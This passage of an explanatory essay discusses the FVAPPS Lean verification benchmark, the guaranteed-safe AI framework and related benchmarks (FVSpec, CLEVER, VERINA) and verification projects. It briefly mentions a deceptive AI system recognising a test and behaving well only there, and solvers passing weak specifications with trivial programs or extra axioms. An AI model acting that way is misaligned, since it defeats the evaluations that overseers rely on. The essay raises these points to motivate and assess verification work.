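Bursuc and colleagues suggest that a random sample of 100 of the 4,715 tasks is enough to reproduce the difference between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A score of 38% on such a sample has a margin of error of about ten points, so a sample of this size couldn't distinguish GPT-5 mini from Claude Opus 4.1.

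Finally, someone should read a random sample of the successful solutions and check whether each program tries to solve the puzzle. Bursuc and colleagues read five solutions for each language and source. If a fifth of the successes were trivial, a sample of five would miss them all about a third of the time, while a sample of 50 would almost certainly include some.

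## What FVAPPS contributes to guaranteed-safe AI and verified code

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals that would require developers to support a safety claim with a proof or a calculated bound on the risk. FVAPPS measures one of the skills this would take, which is writing a program and proving that it meets a given specification. It doesn't measure the ability to write the right specification, which several projects from 2026 suggest is becoming the harder part.

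### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the framework in a position paper whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They argue that tests can't give enough assurance about a powerful AI system. Testers may miss a serious failure, and a deceptive system could recognise the test and behave well only there. Their alternative has three components:

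- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

One of their examples is a language model that translates programs from C to Rust. The specification is that the Rust program behaves the same way as the C program and has none of the listed kinds of vulnerabilities. The world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do.

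FVAPPS needs almost no world model because its theorems only relate a program's inputs to its output. A claim that a household robot will never injure anyone also depends on what happens in the room after the robot moves, so nobody can state it precisely without a model of the room.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Property-based tests are at level 3. Machine-checked proofs are at level 9, which they consider sufficient because people only have to trust the small program that checks the proof. FVAPPS tasks require level 9 proofs of properties taken from level 3 tests. The benchmark does less well on their scale for specifications. Level 5 on that scale is for specifications that AI writes and people audit in full, but people have read only a small sample of the FVAPPS theorems,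 which a model wrote.

In 2024, proving even simple properties of software took a lot of specialised labour. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training AI systems to do most of it. They also suggested replacing neural networks in some systems with ordinary verified software, which AI could write, and noted that large benchmarks would speed up this work. FVAPPS, released nine months later, is such a benchmark.

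Dougherty and Mehta's paper makes a narrower case, about the safety of code that language models write. Dougherty makes the link to guaranteed-safe AI explicit in other work, including a newsletter called *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*. *FVSpec*, a later dataset of Lean theorems from GitHub tests, cites Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal in its first sentence as one of several safety proposals that depend on formal verification.

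### Specifying software and specifying harm

The main doubt about the framework is whether success with software would carry over to the physical world. A sorting function can be fully specified by requiring that its output be in order and contain the same items as the input, but nobody has a similarly short and complete specification for "don't harm people".

Dalrymple and colleagues raise this problem themselves, with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

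A simpler stand-in for harm may match people's judgment in ordinary cases but fail once a capable system optimises for it. In sample 23, a program that always returns zero satisfies every theorem, which is a small example of the same problem.

They reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should aim for, so the difficulty isn't specific to theirs. This is true, but a wrong specification does more damage to an approach that promises a guarantee. They also expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree. They point out that some valuable safety properties are fairly simple, for example that a DNA synthesiser provably can't make certain pathogens. This seems to be their best answer, though it covers only systems with a narrow, well-defined job.

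A similar objection to the world model is that the world may be too complicated to describe accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues would include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps, and the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system is then safe throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The model therefore has to be extremely accurate for the guarantee to be very useful over a long period.

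Because human behaviour is especially hard to predict, they suggest listing a range of things people might do and having the verifier check every one. They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out a dangerous plan would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. But a model good enough to find one plan that works could still be too poor to support a guarantee, which has to cover everything that could go wrong.

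None of this makes FVAPPS a worse measure of proof writing. But even a perfect score would provide evidence about the verifier and very little about the world model or the safety specification.

### Benchmarks that grew out of FVAPPS

FVAPPS is the largest source for the vericoding benchmark of September 2025. Of the benchmark's 12,504 specifications, 7,141 are in Lean, and FVAPPS supplied 4,715 of those. The rest of the benchmark is in Dafny (3,029) and Verus, a verifier for Rust (2,334), where automatic solvers do much of the proving.

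Bursuc and colleagues left the FVAPPS tasks out of their main results because their specifications are weaker. Counting a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it, the success rates were 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for the remaining Lean tasks. Including FVAPPS would have raised the Lean rate to about 36%.

They also gave the models 157 tasks from VERINA in Dafny and Verus, with and without the English description, and found no significant improvement from the English. This makes sense if the specification already contains everything the solver needs, but the specification for a task like sample 23 doesn't.

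*FVSpec* (2026) keeps the FVAPPS pipeline but starts from property-based tests that programmers wrote for their own software. Galois' *About FVSpec* describes the project as an extension of FVAPPS. Galois did the work with funding from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), the British research funder where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 framework came out.

The FVSpec team collected 54,345 tests from public Python projects. Most were copies, largely because dozens of repositories contain versions of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The public release has 7,413 distinct tests from 497 repositories. Claude models translated 2,623 of them into Lean, often in several versions, which gave 9,415 tasks. FVSpec has twice as many tasks as FVAPPS but fewer distinct starting points.

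In FVSpec, the solver receives a Lean translation of the program and only has to prove or disprove the theorems. This prevents it from substituting a program that always returns zero, but the benchmark no longer tests whether a model can write a program that is easy to verify. In 41% of the tasks, a placeholder replaces the translated program, so a proof establishes less.

A theorem derived from an engineer's test may not mean the same thing as the test. In one example from *FVSpec*, a Python program stores public alerts by their reference, so a new alert replaces an older one with the same reference. The Lean version adds each alert to a list that only grows, and its theorem states that adding the alerts one by one gives back the original list. The theorem is true but omits the replacement. The task still scored 0.75 out of 1 on the project's automatic measure of faithfulness.

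Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 each attempted 100 easy and 100 hard tasks, with feedback from Lean as they worked. On average they solved 70% of the easy tasks and 49% of the hard ones. The easy and hard labels are rough because a smaller model assigned them by predicting which tasks an agent could finish, with about 70% accuracy. A proof that relied on an extra axiom could also count as a success.

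### Small benchmarks with curated specifications

CLEVER and VERINA, with 161 and 189 tasks, have far fewer tasks than FVAPPS, and people curated them by hand. They also test whether a model can turn an English description into a specification, which FVAPPS leaves out. A model has to complete four steps to solve a CLEVER task:

1. Write a specification from the English description.
2. Prove that it is equivalent to a reference specification, which a person wrote and the model could not see in the first step.
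3. Write a program.
4. Prove that the program meets the reference specification.

Thakur and colleagues wrote CLEVER's reference specifications in a form Lean can't run, so that a model can't copy them as programs. A runnable specification of the Fibonacci numbers, for example, would define each number as the sum of the two before it, which is nearly the program already. CLEVER instead defines a relation that holds between n and the nth Fibonacci number, and the model still has to find a way to calculate the number.

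VERINA has a looser check on the specifications that models write. A language model tries to prove that the new specification matches the reference, but the attempt is usually inconclusive, and the benchmark then relies on tests.

Bursuc and colleagues gave their nine models the finished CLEVER and VERINA specifications, so the models only had to write programs and proofs, as in FVAPPS. At least one model solved 25% of the VERINA tasks and 8% of the CLEVER tasks, compared with 42% for FVAPPS. CLEVER's low score is more likely due to more demanding specifications and undiscovered errors than to harder programming, because its puzzles come from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises.

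FVAPPS has weak specifications, but they didn't make it easier than VERINA for every model. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 15% of the VERINA tasks but only 6% of the FVAPPS tasks. This may be because an FVAPPS task can require several functions and theorems, and a model must get all of them right to solve the task.

### Half of CLEVER's specifications were wrong

In 2025, Thakur and colleagues gave each system they tested ten minutes per task on the 161 CLEVER tasks, and none completed all four steps on more than one task. The following year, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, by three researchers at Aarhus University, reported results for newer models working as agents that could search Mathlib and revise their proofs. The best result under CLEVER's own rules was 59 tasks.

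Most of the remaining failures were not failures to find a proof. This is how Claude Opus 4.6, running in the coding tool Claude Code, did in its first attempt at matching the reference specifications:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude proved its specification equivalent to the reference | 59 |
| Claude reported an error in the reference | 66 |
| Both specifications were defensible readings of the English | 22 |
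| Claude found an error in its own specification | 9 |
| Claude found errors in both | 1 |
| Claude ran out of time | 4 |

After further runs and a manual inspection, the Aarhus researchers concluded that 80 of the 161 references were wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding and is correcting the benchmark.

The best system completed 96.2% of the tasks with sound premises from start to finish. That rate is too high for success to have required a proof of equivalence with CLEVER's reference specifications, so it depends partly on the agents' own judgment that their specifications were valid. Even so, apart from its errors, CLEVER has gone from nearly impossible to nearly solved in about a year.

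The equivalence check has another weakness. All specifications that no program can satisfy are logically equivalent, so if the reference is contradictory, a model could pass by writing any contradictory specification and proving the two equivalent.

People wrote and reviewed every CLEVER specification by hand, and half were still wrong. So the faults in FVAPPS don't come only from using a language model, and hand-written replacement specifications would need their own audit. An earlier check of CLEVER with property-based tests flagged only 18 tasks, so the Plausible stage of the FVAPPS pipeline probably misses many faults too.

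Repairing 161 specifications one by one is practical, so a small benchmark is better for measuring what a model can do. But a few hundred tasks are too few for much training, and the FVSpec team considers most existing verification benchmarks too small for that purpose. FVAPPS's larger size gives it an advantage for training, provided that training also runs the unit tests to reject trivial programs.

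### Verified software in late 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) has a chapter called "Turning tests into proofs", a title that would also fit FVAPPS.

The project began with fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that an automatic process converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. It also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

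Unlike FVAPPS, the project could use the same basic property for every library: the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Nobody had to work out what each library was for. The property is weak, since a library that returned wrong answers could still satisfy it. But the code already existed, so Claude couldn't replace it with something trivial, and ruling out memory errors closes off a major route for attackers. A weak specification can be very useful when the program is fixed and users care about the property.

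The proofs are also limited to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 MB, and a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, this model is a world model, and the guarantee holds only as far as the model is accurate.

A month later, a Google team published proofs about the software behind the messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof without human guidance. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves, and people guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Chaudhuri also co-wrote CLEVER.

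There are about 250 lines of proof for every line that people have to trust, but reading those 26,000 lines is still a lot of work.

Proof checking is the basis for the argument that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. No checker can do the same for a wrong specification. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that when the cryptography company Succinct used Claude to verify one of its own papers, the proofs needed little human involvement, but writing the definitions and statements they relied on was harder.

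The CLEVER audit supports the argument, since faulty references blocked Claude far more often than difficult proofs did. FVSpec is evidence that the argument has limits, because good models still failed on half of its hard tasks even with the theorems already written. The CLEVER audit also shows that AI can help with specifications, as Dalrymple and colleagues expected. Agents found most of the errors in CLEVER while trying to prove things about it, although people still had to decide whether each one was a real error.

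Even when a program is correctly proved to meet a good specification, the software around it can still have bugs. In *who watches the watchers*, the blogger kirancodes examined lean-zip, a file-compression library that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. Fuzz testing found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The proofs covered only the library and assumed that the runtime was correct. With proofs about machine code, like those for Signal, users don't have to trust the compiler, but they do have to trust a model of the processor.
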